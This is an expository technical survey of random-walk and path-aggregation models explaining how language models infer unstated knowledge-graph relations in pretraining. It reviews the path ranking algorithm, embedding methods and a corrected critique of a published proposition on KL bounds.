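# Random-walk models of how language models learn to infer relations in pretraining

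## Knowledge graphs, random walks and inferred relations

Suppose a language model's training text states in one place that A is B's father and in another that B is C's father, but never states how A is related to C. When asked about this after training, the model answers that A is C's grandfather. The inference is trivial for a person, but it needs explaining in a model, because training only raised the probability of each next word in the text, and the text did not contain this answer.

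Random-walk models are formal accounts of how such answers arise. In these models, the pretraining text is a record of walks through a network of facts, and a language model infers an unstated relation between two entities from the walks that join them. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns only to predict text. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step inference in language models, lists the emergence of this ability from next-token prediction among the field's key puzzles.

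### Facts as a graph

A knowledge graph is a set of triples, each consisting of a head entity, a relation and a tail entity. *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example (DC, is the capital of, USA). The entities are the graph's nodes, and each relation is a labelled arrow from head to tail. *Knowledge Graphs* (2020), a tutorial, also requires that the graph be intended to accumulate and convey knowledge of the real world. Many experiments on language models do not meet this condition because they use invented entities, so that the model cannot have learned the facts elsewhere.

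The family above is a graph with three nodes and two arrows labelled fatherOf, but the grandfatherOf arrow from A to C is missing. Graphs used in practice are much larger. FB15K-237, a benchmark derived from Google's Freebase database, has 14,505 entities, 237 relations and 310,116 triples, or about 21 triples per entity.

A rule is a sequence of relations that implies another relation. Two fatherOf steps imply grandfatherOf. In symbols, a rule for relation $r$ has the form

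$$(e_0,r,e_n)\leftarrow(e_0,r_1,e_1)\wedge\dots\wedge(e_{n-1},r_n,e_n),$$

and the usual shorthand is the list of relations, $h=[r_1,\dots,r_n]$. The grandfather rule never fails, but most useful rules do sometimes. Take "neighbour of, then located in" as a rule for "located in". Portugal borders Spain and Spain is in Europe, which gives the right answer for Portugal. Egypt borders Israel and Israel is in Asia, which gives the wrong one for Egypt.

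An atomic fact is a single triple that the training text states directly. Wang, Tan and colleagues use "atomic" more narrowly, for triples that no rule can derive, and call the others deducible. Their training data contains both kinds.

A random walk is a path made by moving repeatedly from a node to a randomly chosen neighbour, and the transition probability is the chance of one such move. In *Understanding the Reasoning Ability of Language Models*, Wang, Amayuelas and colleagues (2024) give every neighbour of a node $e$ the same chance, whatever the labels on the arrows. This chance is $1/|C(e)|$, where $C(e)$ is the set of neighbours. In a toy graph, Egypt has three neighbours (Israel, Libya and Sudan), and each of those has two outgoing arrows, one back to Egypt and one to its continent. The walk Egypt, Libya, Africa has probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, as do the walks through Sudan to Africa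 and through Israel to Asia. The total is 1/3 for Africa and 1/6 for Asia, so the fallible rule of inferring a country's continent from its neighbours still favours the right continent. The path-aggregation hypothesis is, roughly, that a language model's answers behave like a weighted sum of such path probabilities.

Wang, Amayuelas and colleagues turn walks into training text by writing each step as a three-token sentence and joining the sentences from one walk into a paragraph, such as "Egypt neighborOf Libya. Libya locatedIn Africa." They claim only that one can view a corpus as if its documents arose this way, not that real documents do.

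### What next-token training minimises

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In many graph experiments each entity and each relation is one token. Given the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for every possible next token, and the probability of a whole sequence is the product of these. For a sequence of three tokens, the general definition in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) comes to

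$$P_\theta(w_1,w_2,w_3)=P_\theta(w_1)\,P_\theta(w_2\mid w_1)\,P_\theta(w_3\mid w_1,w_2),$$

with $\theta$ for the model's parameters. The next-token loss is the negative logarithm of this product, which makes it a sum with one term per token. If the model gives B a probability of 1/4 after "A fatherOf", that token costs $\log_2 4=2$ bits. Once training has raised the probability to 1/2, it costs 1 bit. (Wang, Amayuelas and colleagues print the loss without its minus sign. Minimising the printed formula would make the training text as improbable as possible, so this is plainly a slip.)

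The loss for a single triple has three terms: one for the head, one for the relation given the head, and one for the tail given both. Only the tail term measures whether the model knows the fact. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) points out that the context often doesn't determine the other tokens. For example, any relation of the mother can follow "the mother of a's". Controlled studies often keep only the term for the final answer, which Zhang and Chen call the answer-only loss. Language models train on every token, so results under the answer-only loss may not hold for them.

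Part of the cost stays however long training goes on. Say A has two children, B and D, and after "A fatherOf" the text continues with B nine times in ten. Entropy measures the uncertainty of such a distribution, as $H(P)=-\sum_i P_i\log_2 P_i$. It comes to 0.47 bits here, against 1 bit for a fair coin. A model that put probability 1/2 on each child would pay 1 bit on average. The excess, 0.53 bits, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

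$$\mathrm{KL}(P,Q)=\sum_i P_i\log_2\frac{P_i}{Q_i},$$

with $P$ for the text and $Q$ for the model. It is zero only when the two distributions agree. Minimising the average loss therefore amounts to pulling the model's distribution towards the text's. Researchers also use KL divergence to compare a trained model's output with the output that a theory predicts, and there one has to watch the order of the arguments, since swapping $P$ and $Q$ in this example gives 0.74 bits.

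### Three tasks that share a graph

Work on inference over graphs covers at least three different tasks. In the family example they look like this:

| Task | Prompt | Correct continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Completing a missing edge | A grandfatherOf | C |
| Answering a two-hop question | A fatherOf fatherOf | C |
| Writing a path | A C | A B C |

In edge completion, the prompt gives no hint of the rule. "A grandfatherOf" does not mention fathers, so the model has to learn the link between two fatherOf arrows and one grandfatherOf arrow from other families, for which the training text contains all three. Asking how A relates to C, as at the start of this section, is the same task with the relation missing instead of the tail. In their synthetic graphs, Wang, Tan and colleagues test only triples that follow by a rule from the training triples, and they offer ten candidate tails, so guessing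 scores 10%. Wang, Amayuelas and colleagues treat every entity in the graph as a candidate and accept any correct tail. Because of these differences, accuracies should not be compared across the two studies.

A two-hop question gives both relations and omits only the entity in the middle, called the bridge entity, which is B in the family. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) define the general $k$-hop case, in which the input is a head entity and a list of relations $r_1,\dots,r_k$, and the target is the tail at the end of the chain. In their example, "the spouse of the performer of Imagine", the bridge is John Lennon. The model needs no rule here because the question lists the relations, but it does need both particular facts. In the artificial world that Zhang and Chen built, every entity has ten outgoing arrows with ten different relations, so a head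 and two relations lead to one answer along one path, and there are no other paths to sum over.

Edge completion is a weak test of two-hop ability. Chad borders six African countries, and a model could lack the facts about any one of them and still complete "Chad locatedIn" correctly from the other five. A model could also follow fatherOf twice but fail to complete a grandfather edge because it hasn't connected the result to the word "grandfather".

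In path-writing tasks, there are no relation labels, and the model must write the route itself. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *ALPINE*, train a model on sequences of the form "s t s a b c t", which give the source s and the target t, then a path from s to t. At test time the model gets a new pair and can write any valid path between them. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, use a graph in which many separate branches leave one root. The prompt is the leaf at the end of a branch, and the only correct output is the route from the root to that leaf. Once the model has written a node, it can use that node to predict the next. The first step out of the root is hard because the model must choose the right branch before it has written any of that branch's nodes.

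### Implicit reasoning, and two kinds of path

Implicit reasoning means inferring an answer without writing out the intermediate steps, whereas a model using chain of thought writes the steps as text before answering. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) illustrates the difference with invented characters. Russ's spouse is Hay, Hay was born in a city called Showing, and the model is asked where Russ's spouse was born. With chain of thought, the model first writes that Russ's spouse is Hay, so the name is already in the text when it has to recall the birthplace. Without chain of thought, the model must output "Showing" immediately, so it has to recall both facts within a single forward pass, which is one run of the network from the input to the probabilities for the next token.

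Some papers use the term "implicit reasoning" more loosely. Kohli and colleagues define it as reasoning within a single forward pass, while Wang, Tan and colleagues define it as drawing new conclusions without explicit training to produce chains of thought. Their tasks also differ, since one group studies two-hop questions and the other studies edge completion. Path writing falls between implicit and explicit reasoning because the model writes out the intermediate nodes but chooses the first one without writing any reasoning.

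Random-walk accounts concern inference from facts stored in a model's parameters, when the prompt contains only the question. Models can also infer relationships from facts given in the prompt. *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests of 11 open-weight models, from about 600 million to 70 billion parameters, on 14 kinds of relational problem, including family trees. Each prompt stated two relationships among three entities, and the larger models reliably inferred most of the unstated ones.

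Much depends on how the training data presented the facts stored in a model's parameters. An observed path is a chain of facts that appears as one sequence in the training data. A concatenated path exists in the graph, but its parts appear only in separate training sequences. In the format of *ALPINE*, the sequence "A C A B C" makes the path from A to C an observed one. If the two sequences "A B A B" and "B C B C" replace it, the graph keeps the same two arrows, but no training sequence runs from A to C, so the path is concatenated.

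The studies draw similar graphs but differ in whether a chain appears whole in one training example or is concatenated from several. Wang, Amayuelas and colleagues train on whole walks, so many chains appear in their data as observed paths. Wang, Tan and colleagues make each triple a separate training example, so every chain of two or more arrows in their data is concatenated. An explanation that relies on paths "seen" in pretraining therefore needs further argument before it applies to their models. Noroozizadeh and colleagues train on every arrow singly and on some full routes, and the test routes are concatenated.

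Two-hop studies add a type of sentence that fits neither description. "The birthplace of the mother of a is c" gives the two ends of a chain and its relations but leaves out the bridge, a's mother. Experimenters usually include such composed sentences for some entities and withhold them for others. The training data includes the atomic facts about these held-out entities, but no composed examples in which they appear. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) found that models tend to fail on held-out entities even when they recall both facts.

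### What a transformer computes

Most of the derivations assume a transformer, the standard network for language models, or a simplified version of one. The network represents each token as an embedding, a learned vector of $d$ numbers, and adds a vector for the token's position. The resulting vectors then pass through a sequence of layers.

A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions. The network multiplies the vectors by learned matrices to obtain queries $Q$, keys $K$ and values $V$, each with $d_k$ numbers per position, and computes

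$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V.$$

In attention, a position receives more of an earlier position's value when its query matches that position's key more closely. In "A fatherOf", attention carries information about A to the position of fatherOf, where the model predicts B. The feed-forward part then transforms the vector at each position separately, as $\max(0,XW_1+b_1)W_2+b_2$. Balesni and colleagues, relying on earlier work, locate most stored facts in these feed-forward parts, within a few neighbouring layers.

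After the last layer, the network multiplies the final vector by an output matrix to get a score, or logit, $z_k$ for each token $k$ in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities, $e^{z_k}/\sum_\ell e^{z_\ell}$. If there are only two candidate tokens and one has a logit 2 higher than the other, its probability is about 88%. Equating a sum over paths with the model's logits is therefore a different claim from equating it with the model's probabilities.

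The fixed order of the layers constrains how a model answers two-hop questions. The model must identify the bridge entity, which links the two facts, before it reaches the layer that stores the second fact, or the forward pass will end before it can use that fact. Embeddings can be arbitrary labels, with the facts stored in the matrices that act on them, or their relative positions can reflect the shape of the graph. Noroozizadeh and colleagues argue that trained models tend towards the latter.

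### The central question

The loss is a sum over tokens that occur in the training text. If "A grandfatherOf" never occurs there, no term of the sum contains the probability of C after that prompt. Two models could fit the text equally well while one gives C a probability of 0.99 and the other gives it almost none. The probability a model learns for C therefore depends on the parameters this prompt shares with prompts in the training text (the embeddings of A and grandfatherOf, and the layers) and on how gradient training, which repeatedly makes small adjustments to the parameters to lower the loss, sets them. The question is when training to predict the next token makes a model assign high probability to a fact not stated in its training text.

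## Predicting a missing link from random walks

Knowledge graphs built from the web or by volunteers lack many true facts, and researchers used random walks to infer the missing triples well before they tried to do so with language models. Their main tool was the path ranking algorithm. *Relational retrieval using a combination of path-constrained random walks* (Lao and Cohen, 2010) developed it for searching the scientific literature, and *Random Walk Inference and Learning in A Large Scale Knowledge Base* (Lao, Mitchell and Cohen, 2011) adapted it to knowledge graphs. Wang, Amayuelas and colleagues later borrowed its scoring rule to describe a language model's answers.

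### One weight per relation sequence

An earlier method, random walk with restart, measures how close a node is to a starting point by how often a walker who keeps returning to the start visits it. The trained version gives each relation one weight, which makes the walker more or less likely to follow edges with that label. Lao and Cohen objected that the same edge can help in one context and mislead in another. For example, when the task is to suggest references for a new paper given its year, the papers published that year are poor suggestions, but the papers they cite are better ones. Both routes use the "published in" edge, so a single weight for that edge cannot favour one route and penalise the other.

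The path ranking algorithm therefore gives each sequence of relations a weight. After training on papers about yeast, it weighted the short route from the year at −39.1 and the longer one at +29.3. Across eight tasks on yeast and fruit-fly papers, it beat the trained restart walk by 2% to 8% in mean average precision, though two of the eight gains were not statistically significant. Mean average precision is a ranking score that is highest when every correct answer comes before every wrong one.

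For a knowledge graph, the algorithm trains a separate model for each relation $r$. Each query is a head entity $s$, and the candidates are the possible tail entities.

The algorithm begins by listing the relation sequences that might serve as rules for $r$, up to a maximum length. Listing every sequence soon becomes impractical as that length increases. The graph that Lao and colleagues used had, on average, 15,376 sequences of up to three relations and 1.9 million of up to four. They cut the 1.9 million to 792 by keeping a sequence only if at least 1% of the training queries could follow it to some node and it reached a correct answer at least once.

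The next step is to compute, for each remaining sequence $P=R_1\dots R_\ell$, the probability $h_{s,P}(e)$ that a walk from $s$ following those relations ends at $e$. With an empty sequence, the walk stays at $s$ with probability 1. Each further relation extends the walk by one step:

$$h_{s,P}(e)=\sum_{e'}h_{s,P'}(e')\,\frac{R_\ell(e',e)}{|R_\ell(e',\cdot)|}.$$

Here $P'$ is $P$ without its last relation, and $R_\ell(e',e)$ is 1 if an edge labelled $R_\ell$ runs from $e'$ to $e$ and 0 otherwise. The denominator counts the edges with that label that leave $e'$. Lao and colleagues illustrate this with athletes. Hines Ward plays for the Steelers, who play in the NFL, so a walk from him along "plays for team, team plays in league" reaches the NFL with probability 1. Eli Manning plays for the Giants, but the graph has a single node for the NFL football team and the MLB baseball team of that name.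 The same walk from him reaches each league with probability 1/2, whereas a logical rule would conclude that he plays in both.

These probabilities become the features of a logistic regression. For a training pair $(s,t)$, the vector $x$ holds $h_{s,P}(t)$ for every sequence, and the label is 1 if the graph contains $(s,r,t)$. The model predicts

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta\cdot x}},$$

with one weight $\theta_P$ per sequence, and training maximises the likelihood of the labels minus a penalty on large weights. The penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, which reduced the 792 sequences to 271. Since almost every node is a wrong answer to a given query, training uses only a sample of the wrong ones. Lao and Cohen rank them with all weights set to 1 and take those at positions 1, 3, 6, 10 and so on, so the sample is densest among the wrong answers that look most plausible.

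Finally, the algorithm ranks the candidates for a new query by the weighted sum

$$\mathrm{score}(e;s)=\sum_P\theta_P\,h_{s,P}(e).$$

The weights don't measure how reliable the rules are. Nickel, Murphy and colleagues (2015), in *A Review of Relational Machine Learning for Knowledge Graphs*, list weights learned for predicting which college a person attended. The rule "drafted by a team, which belongs to a school" was right every time it applied and has a weight of 2.62. The rule "born in a place, where other people were born, who studied at a college" was right 10% of the time and has a weight of 6.4. Many people are born in the same place, so each walk through a birthplace has a tiny probability, and the rule probably needs a large weight to affect the score at all.

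### Two ways to take a step

Suppose country A has three neighbours, two located in continent X and one in continent Y, and the graph lacks A's own continent. Under the formula above, each step chooses only among edges with the required relation. The first step of "neighbour of, then located in" reaches each neighbour with probability 1/3. The second step then has only one edge to follow, so the rule gives

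$$X:\ \tfrac13+\tfrac13=\tfrac23,\qquad Y:\ \tfrac13.$$

If each step instead chooses among all outgoing edges, as in the Egypt example, each neighbour has two, one back to A and one to its continent. This halves both values, to 1/3 for X and 1/6 for Y. The remaining probability of 1/2 is for walks that return to A, which follow the sequence "neighbour of, neighbour of" instead.

Both papers by Lao and his co-authors use the first version. Nickel and colleagues describe the algorithm with the second. Wang, Amayuelas and colleagues do too, which matches how they generated their training walks. The choice hardly matters in this example, because X gets twice the value of Y either way, and doubling the rule's weight makes the two versions' scores identical.

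The choice of normalisation matters when the neighbours have different numbers of edges. Suppose each of the two neighbours in X borders four countries, so that it has five outgoing edges, while the neighbour in Y still has two. The first version still gives 2/3 for X and 1/3 for Y. The second gives X $2\cdot\frac13\cdot\frac15=\frac{2}{15}$, which is less than the 1/6 for Y, so the rule favours the wrong continent. No positive weight on the rule can fix this, because the weight multiplies both values. A reported mismatch between a model and "path aggregation" could therefore come from how the paths were normalised.

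### The test on NELL

Lao and colleagues tested the algorithm on the output of NELL, the Never-Ending Language Learner, a program that had been extracting facts from web pages since January 2010. Its graph held about 500,000 triples, some of them wrong. For each of the 48 relations with more than 100 instances, they tested the algorithm on two tasks, predicting the tail from the head and the head from the tail.

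In cross-validation over these 96 tasks, they measured the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the first answer is always correct and 0.5 if the first correct answer always comes second. With sequences of up to three relations, path ranking scored 0.516, compared with 0.471 for the trained restart walk and 0.456 for the untrained one. With at most two relations, path ranking scored only 0.307, so allowing a third relation improved the score far more than the finer weighting did.

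Cross-validation counts a true answer as wrong if the graph lacks it. For a second test, the researchers paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge new predictions from path ranking and from N-FOIL, the program that NELL was already using to learn logical rules. They compared the two on the eight relations for which N-FOIL had found confident rules. For each relation, they sorted the predictions by confidence and checked all of the top 10, a sample of 50 from the top 100 and another 50 from the top 1,000. Five workers judged each of these predictions.

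| Share judged correct, average of eight relations | Path ranking | N-FOIL |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Top 100 | 0.668 | 0.38 |
| Top 1,000 | 0.615 | 0.07 |

Lao and colleagues emphasise the middle row, where precision nearly doubles. However, N-FOIL's rules applied to fewer than 100 queries for six of the eight relations, and the scoring counts every missing prediction as an error. For teams' home stadiums, the rules applied to only two teams, which limited N-FOIL's precision in the top 100 to about 0.02, the score it received. On the two relations where N-FOIL had at least 100 predictions, the methods were about equal. Path ranking scored 0.84 to N-FOIL's 0.80 on athletes' leagues, and 0.78 to 0.82 on athletes' sports. Path ranking's advantage was coverage. It produced answers for 6,599 queries per relation on average, with about 60% of the top 1,000 correct. The 60% is a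 rough estimate, because the workers' verdict agreed with an author's own label for only 74 of 100 sampled predictions.

Some of the sequences with the highest weights use base rates rather than facts about the particular entity. One of the top two for predicting an athlete's league goes from the athlete to the category "athlete", then to a random member of that category, then to that member's league. The resulting probabilities are each league's share of all athletes. A weighted sum over paths can therefore get common answers right without using facts specific to the entity in the query.

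### What the walks miss

Madagascar has no land neighbours, so in a graph with only "neighbour of" and "located in" edges, no walk leads from it to any continent if the link to its own continent is missing. Every feature is therefore zero, and every continent scores zero whatever the weights.

Toutanova and Chen, in *Observed versus latent features for knowledge base and text inference*, measured how much can depend on connections of this kind. Their simplest model is path ranking with a maximum path length of one, so it uses only direct links between the two entities. In FB15K, a benchmark drawn from Freebase, the training data already linked 81% of the test pairs directly by some other relation, often a near-duplicate or an inverse of the one to predict. The direct-link model had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.791 on this benchmark, against 0.631 for an embedding model. They then removed the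 redundant relations and all test pairs with a direct link to produce FB15K-237, where the direct-link model fell to 0.063 and the embedding model to 0.253. Full path ranking could still have used longer routes, so this drop is an extreme case.

New edges can restore the connection. When Toutanova and Chen added links between entities that appear in the same sentence on the web, the score of a model based on direct links and entity frequencies rose from 0.193 to 0.396 on the test pairs that had such sentences.

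A second difficulty is that a rule may connect the right entities but occur too rarely for the regression to weight it. The algorithm drops sequences that few training queries support and treats the rest as unrelated features. If some of the graph's relations come from text, "was born in, city of" and "is a native of, city of" are two features, and evidence for one doesn't help the other. *Chains of Reasoning over Entities, Relations, and Text using Recurrent Neural Networks* (Das, Neelakantan and colleagues, 2016) used a graph with more than 50,000 relation types, nearly half of them phrases from web text. It replaced the separate weights with a recurrent network that reads a vector for each relation along the path, so similar sequences get similar scores. The network's mean average precision was 70.1, compared with 64.4 for path ranking.

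Das and colleagues also show why a rule's validity can depend on the entity it starts from. JFK and Yankee Stadium are both located in New York City, which is located in New York State. The sequence "located in, located in" is decent evidence that an airport serves a state, but no evidence that a stadium does. Path ranking gives both the same score, because both walks have probability 1 and share one weight. The features vary with the head entity, as they did for Ward and Manning, but the weights are the same for every entity. Wang, Amayuelas and colleagues suspect that the problem gets worse for rules longer than two relations.

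Adding the types of the entities along the path raised the recurrent network's score to 73.3, while path ranking with types stayed at 64.2. Path ranking may not have improved because splitting a sequence by type makes each version rarer, which brings back the previous difficulty. Lao and Cohen had tried a more direct remedy in 2010, adding weights for particular answers and for particular pairs of query and answer. On the yeast citation task, this raised mean average precision from 16.9 to 19.1, but the method needed at least a thousand training queries to avoid overfitting, and a weight for one pair doesn't help predict a pair absent from training. *Learning Relational Features with Backward Random Walks* (Lao, Minkov and Cohen, 2015) extended path ranking to longer rules and to rules that name specific entities.

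### Scoring a link without a path

Embedding methods represent each entity as a learned vector and score a triple from the vectors alone. In TransE, one of the simplest, each relation is also a vector, and the score of $(e_i,r_k,e_j)$ is

$$f=-d(\mathbf e_i+\mathbf r_k,\mathbf e_j),$$

where $d$ is a distance. A true triple should have a tail that lies close to the head shifted by the relation. RESCAL gives each relation a matrix instead and scores the triple as $\mathbf e_i^\top W_k\,\mathbf e_j$, which lets any component of the head's vector interact with any component of the tail's. A common way to train such models is to replace the head or tail of a true triple with another entity and adjust the vectors until the true triple scores higher than the altered one.

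TransE can compose relations without following a path. In the family example, A, B and C could sit at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, with fatherOf as a shift of +1. If the model has learned from other families that grandfatherOf is a shift of +2, then adding grandfatherOf to A gives C. The model needs the edges through B during training to place A and C correctly, but it doesn't look up B or any walk when it makes a prediction. (Some methods do learn their vectors from random walks.) TransE can lose detail, because if A has a second child, D, a perfect fit to both fatherOf triples puts B and D at the same point.

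The two approaches tend to fail on different relations. Nickel and colleagues give marriage as an example that suits path models. Each couple is a separate small cluster, so an embedding model such as RESCAL needs many dimensions to keep thousands of couples apart, whereas a path model needs only the rule that if Mary is married to John, John is married to Mary. Embeddings can score any pair of entities, connected or not, but a good score need not reflect an inference about that pair. The embedding model reached 0.253 on FB15K-237, but Toutanova and Chen got 0.235 from a model that used only information about which entities commonly fill each position of a relation.

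Google's Knowledge Vault, a very large graph extracted automatically from the web, used both path ranking and a neural network over entity and relation embeddings. On a subset of Freebase, path ranking had an area under the ROC curve of 0.884, meaning it scored a random true triple above a random false one 88.4% of the time. The neural network had 0.882, and a classifier that took both scores as input reached 0.911.

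## Language models as aggregators of reasoning paths

Researchers wrote the path ranking algorithm to fill gaps in graphs. Wang and Wang (2023), in *Reasoning Ability Emerges in Large Language Models as Aggregation of Reasoning Paths*, proposed that a language model learns to do much the same thing as a by-product of learning to predict the next token. They also concluded that models acquire their reasoning ability in pretraining rather than in fine-tuning, the later stage of training on narrower tasks. A year later, Wang, Amayuelas and colleagues turned the proposal into a proposition and formulas that make it specific enough to check. They call it one of many valid ways to explain how models may learn to reason.

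### The corpus as a set of walks

In this account, the documents in a pretraining corpus trace paths through a hidden graph, whose nodes are concepts and whose edges are the statements or arguments that lead from one concept to another. One document may go from heavy rain to floods to insurance claims, while others get from heavy rain to insurance claims by different paths. The hypothesis is that a model asked to relate the two concepts combines these paths, giving some more weight than others. It may write out the intermediate concepts as a chain of thought or answer directly.

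Nobody has the hidden graph of a real corpus, so Wang, Amayuelas and colleagues work with two substitutes. One is a graph they build from worked solutions to maths problems and similar tasks. They run each solution through a pretrained model and average its internal vectors up to each step to represent the state of the reasoning at that step. They then cluster similar states into nodes. To produce a walk, they copy a few consecutive steps from one solution, jump to a step in the same node that may come from another solution, and continue from there. This yields new training text but no path probabilities, so they can use it to test whether training on walks helps, but not to test a formula for how a model weights them.

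The other substitute is a knowledge graph, whose path probabilities can be computed. The training walks start at entities chosen uniformly at random and stop at a maximum length $L_{max}$. The researchers pack the resulting paragraphs, with separators between them, into chunks of equal length, so the model's context can contain several unrelated walks at once.

### From walks to a probability

The account begins with the probability that a random walk from $e_0$ follows the rule $h=[r_1,\dots,r_n]$ and ends at $e_n$:

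$$P(e_n\mid e_0,h)=\sum_{\text{paths following }h}\ \prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{|C(e_{i-1})|}.$$

The sum runs over every path in the graph with the right sequence of labels. As in path ranking, the score of a candidate tail $e$ for the query $(e_1,r)$ is a weighted sum over rules:

$$S_w(e\mid e_1,r)=\sum_h w_r(h)\,P(e\mid e_1,h).$$

Path ranking needs only an order of candidates, but a comparison with a language model needs probabilities, so Wang, Amayuelas and colleagues pass the scores through a softmax:

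$$P_w(e\mid e_1,r)=\frac{\exp(S_w(e\mid e_1,r)/T)}{\sum_{e'}\exp(S_w(e'\mid e_1,r)/T)},\qquad T=0.01.$$

The temperature $T$ brings the scores to the scale of a model's logits. Path probabilities lie between 0 and 1, and dividing by $T = 0.01$ multiplies the differences between them by 100. The model's distribution is a softmax over the entity logits after the prompt "$e_1$ $r$", excluding the logits of relation tokens.

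Take country A from the previous section, with two neighbours in continent X and one in continent Y. When each step chooses among all neighbours, the rule "neighbour of, then located in" gives 1/3 for X and 1/6 for Y. If this is the only rule and its weight is 1, the odds of X against Y are

$$e^{(1/3-1/6)/0.01}=e^{16.7},$$

or about 17 million to 1.

### Fitting the weights

The weights come from a logistic regression, as they do in path ranking, but the justification is new. If one draws heads and tails independently and uniformly, Bayes' rule gives

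$$P_w(e_2\mid e_1,r)=\frac{P_w(r\mid e_1,e_2)}{\sum_{e}P_w(r\mid e_1,e)}.$$

It is then enough to model the chance that $r$ links a given pair. Wang, Amayuelas and colleagues take this chance to be proportional to $\exp S_w$ and then simplify the task to a yes-or-no question about each pair, with

$$p=\frac{\exp S_w(e_2\mid e_1,r)}{1+\exp S_w(e_2\mid e_1,r)}.$$

The positive examples are triples with relation $r$, and the negative ones are triples with other relations.

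Searching the graph for paths between pairs that $r$ already links keeps the number of rules manageable. A rule is kept if it is within a maximum length $N_{max}$ and has more than a set number of such paths. All other rules get weight zero. The unweighted variant, $P_s$, gives every remaining rule a weight of 1. It still depends partly on the data, because the search discards rules that seldom connect such pairs.

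The regression doesn't include the temperature. If two candidates' fitted scores differ by 0.1, their odds of having the relation differ by about 11% in the regression. In $P_w$, the same difference makes one candidate $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely as the other. The ranking of the candidates doesn't change, but the odds in $P_w$ can be far more extreme than those in the regression that produced its weights.

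The training examples also don't match the final ranking, because every negative pair has some link, while the final softmax ranks all entities, most of which may have no direct link to the head. The published description also doesn't specify whether the search excludes the edge that the regression predicts. If the edge stays in, the one-step rule $[r]$ has a positive probability for every positive example and can receive much of the weight, which is useless at test time, when the edge is missing.

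### Proposition 2.1 and its proof

Wang, Amayuelas and colleagues measure how far a trained model is from the aggregate with the divergence $\mathrm{KL}[P_w,P_{LM}]$. Proposition 2.1 is their reason for treating this number as evidence about rules. It supposes that the model "effectively learned the random walk data distribution", and concludes that

$$\mathrm{KL}[P_w(e\mid e_1,r),P_{LM}(e\mid e_1,r)]\ \le\ \mathrm{KL}[P_w(h\mid e_1,r),P_{LM}(h\mid e_1,r)].$$

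The left side compares two distributions over answers. The right side compares two distributions over rules.

The proof starts by writing both answer distributions as mixtures, in which one draws a rule and then follows it to an endpoint:

$$P_{LM}(e\mid e_1,r)=\sum_h P(e\mid e_1,h)\,P_{LM}(h\mid e_1,r),$$

and likewise for $P_w$. The next step uses the log sum inequality, which holds for any non-negative numbers $a_h$ and $b_h$:

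$$\Big(\sum_h a_h\Big)\log\frac{\sum_h a_h}{\sum_h b_h}\ \le\ \sum_h a_h\log\frac{a_h}{b_h}.$$

For each endpoint $e$, let $a_h$ be the term for rule $h$ in the aggregate's mixture and $b_h$ the corresponding term in the model's. The factor $P(e\mid e_1,h)$ appears in both and cancels inside the logarithm. Adding up over endpoints gives

$$\mathrm{KL}[P_w(e),P_{LM}(e)]\ \le\ \sum_h\Big(\sum_e P(e\mid e_1,h)\Big)P_w(h)\log\frac{P_w(h)}{P_{LM}(h)},$$

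with $e_1$ and $r$ left out where they are not needed. If the sum in the large brackets is 1 for every rule, what remains is the divergence between the rule distributions, and the proof is complete.

The published version mistakenly omits the logarithm after the first step and prints the fraction upside down. The last sum before the conclusion is then $\sum_h P_w(h)\,P_{LM}(h)/P_w(h)$, which equals 1 however much the two distributions differ. Restoring the logarithm and inverting the fraction fixes this, leaving only the problems in the assumptions.

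### Where the derivation fails

The proof treats $P_w$ as a mixture over rules, but $P_w$ is defined as a softmax of a weighted sum. In the country example, a mixture with a single rule makes X twice as likely as Y, matching the path probabilities, while the softmax makes X 17 million times as likely as Y. The regression weights also differ from mixture weights because they can be negative and need not sum to one.

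Changing the temperature would not make the two distributions agree. With $T\approx0.24$, the exponentials for X and Y are 4 and 2, which restores the ratio of 2 to 1. But an entity that no walk reaches has score 0, so its exponential is $e^0=1$. In a graph of 227 entities, the size of the Countries dataset in the experiments, the other 225 entities would together receive 97% of the probability, whereas the mixture gives them none.

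The inequality can fail with $P_w$ as defined. Suppose only one rule is available, and the model follows it and answers X with probability 2/3 and Y with probability 1/3. The aggregate uses the same rule, so the two rule distributions are identical and the right side is zero. The softmax puts almost all its probability on X, so the left side is about $\log_2(3/2)=0.58$ bits.

Replacing the softmax with a mixture does not fully fix the proof, which also requires each rule's probabilities to sum to one over the endpoints. Under the stated uniform walk they usually don't, and the mixture is then not a probability distribution. In the country example, they sum to only 1/2 because the other half of the walks return to A.

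Rescaling it afterwards doesn't make the inequality hold. Suppose an entity has ten neighbours, each with one outgoing edge. Nine are on walks that follow rule 1 and end at X, and one is on a walk that follows rule 2 and ends at Y, so the rules' total probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1.

| | Probability of rule 1 | Probability of rule 2 | X after rescaling | Y after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
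| Model | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1/12 | 11/12 |

The divergence between the rule distributions is 0.21 bits, but between the answers it is 0.86 bits, four times the supposed upper bound.

A corrected version of the inequality does hold. Each step must choose only among edges with the required relation, as in Lao's version of path ranking, and walks that get stuck at an entity without such an edge must be excluded. Each rule's endpoint probabilities then sum to one. If the model and the aggregate are both mixtures of these same endpoint distributions, the inequality follows because putting two distributions through the same random process cannot move them further apart. The corrected version does not cover the divergences that Wang, Amayuelas and colleagues computed, because those use the softmax.

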